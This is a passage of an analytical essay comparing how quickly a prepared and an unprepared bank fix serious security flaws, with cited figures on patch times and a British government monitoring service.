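The 36 worst flaws stay open 38 days longer at the unprepared bank. All of that delay comes before the scan begins, and the engineers work equally fast in both versions. The table understates the unprepared bank's disadvantage because it is based on the assumption that the bank ranks the findings sensibly and finds an equally good replacement for the model that disappeared on day 23. It also leaves out the payment code that a programmer uploaded on day 2 because nobody had told him not to.

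In other respects the comparison is too harsh. If the lawyers had started their review while staff were compiling the list, the bank could have decided on day 29, which would cut the gap from 38 days to 26. A determined chief executive might settle who leads in one phone call. The list would be harder to speed up, because staff have to find the systems one by one.

Slow repairs are common. The median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Steelwise, which cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. There is some evidence that a standing arrangement can shorten the wait. A British government service monitors public bodies' internet-facing systems, tells the owner how to repair each flaw and follows up until the repair is done. According to government figures cited by longform.social, the time to fix flaws in internet address records fell from 50 days to 8, and the time to fix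 other flaws fell from 53 to 32. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group, so other improvements may account for part of the fall.
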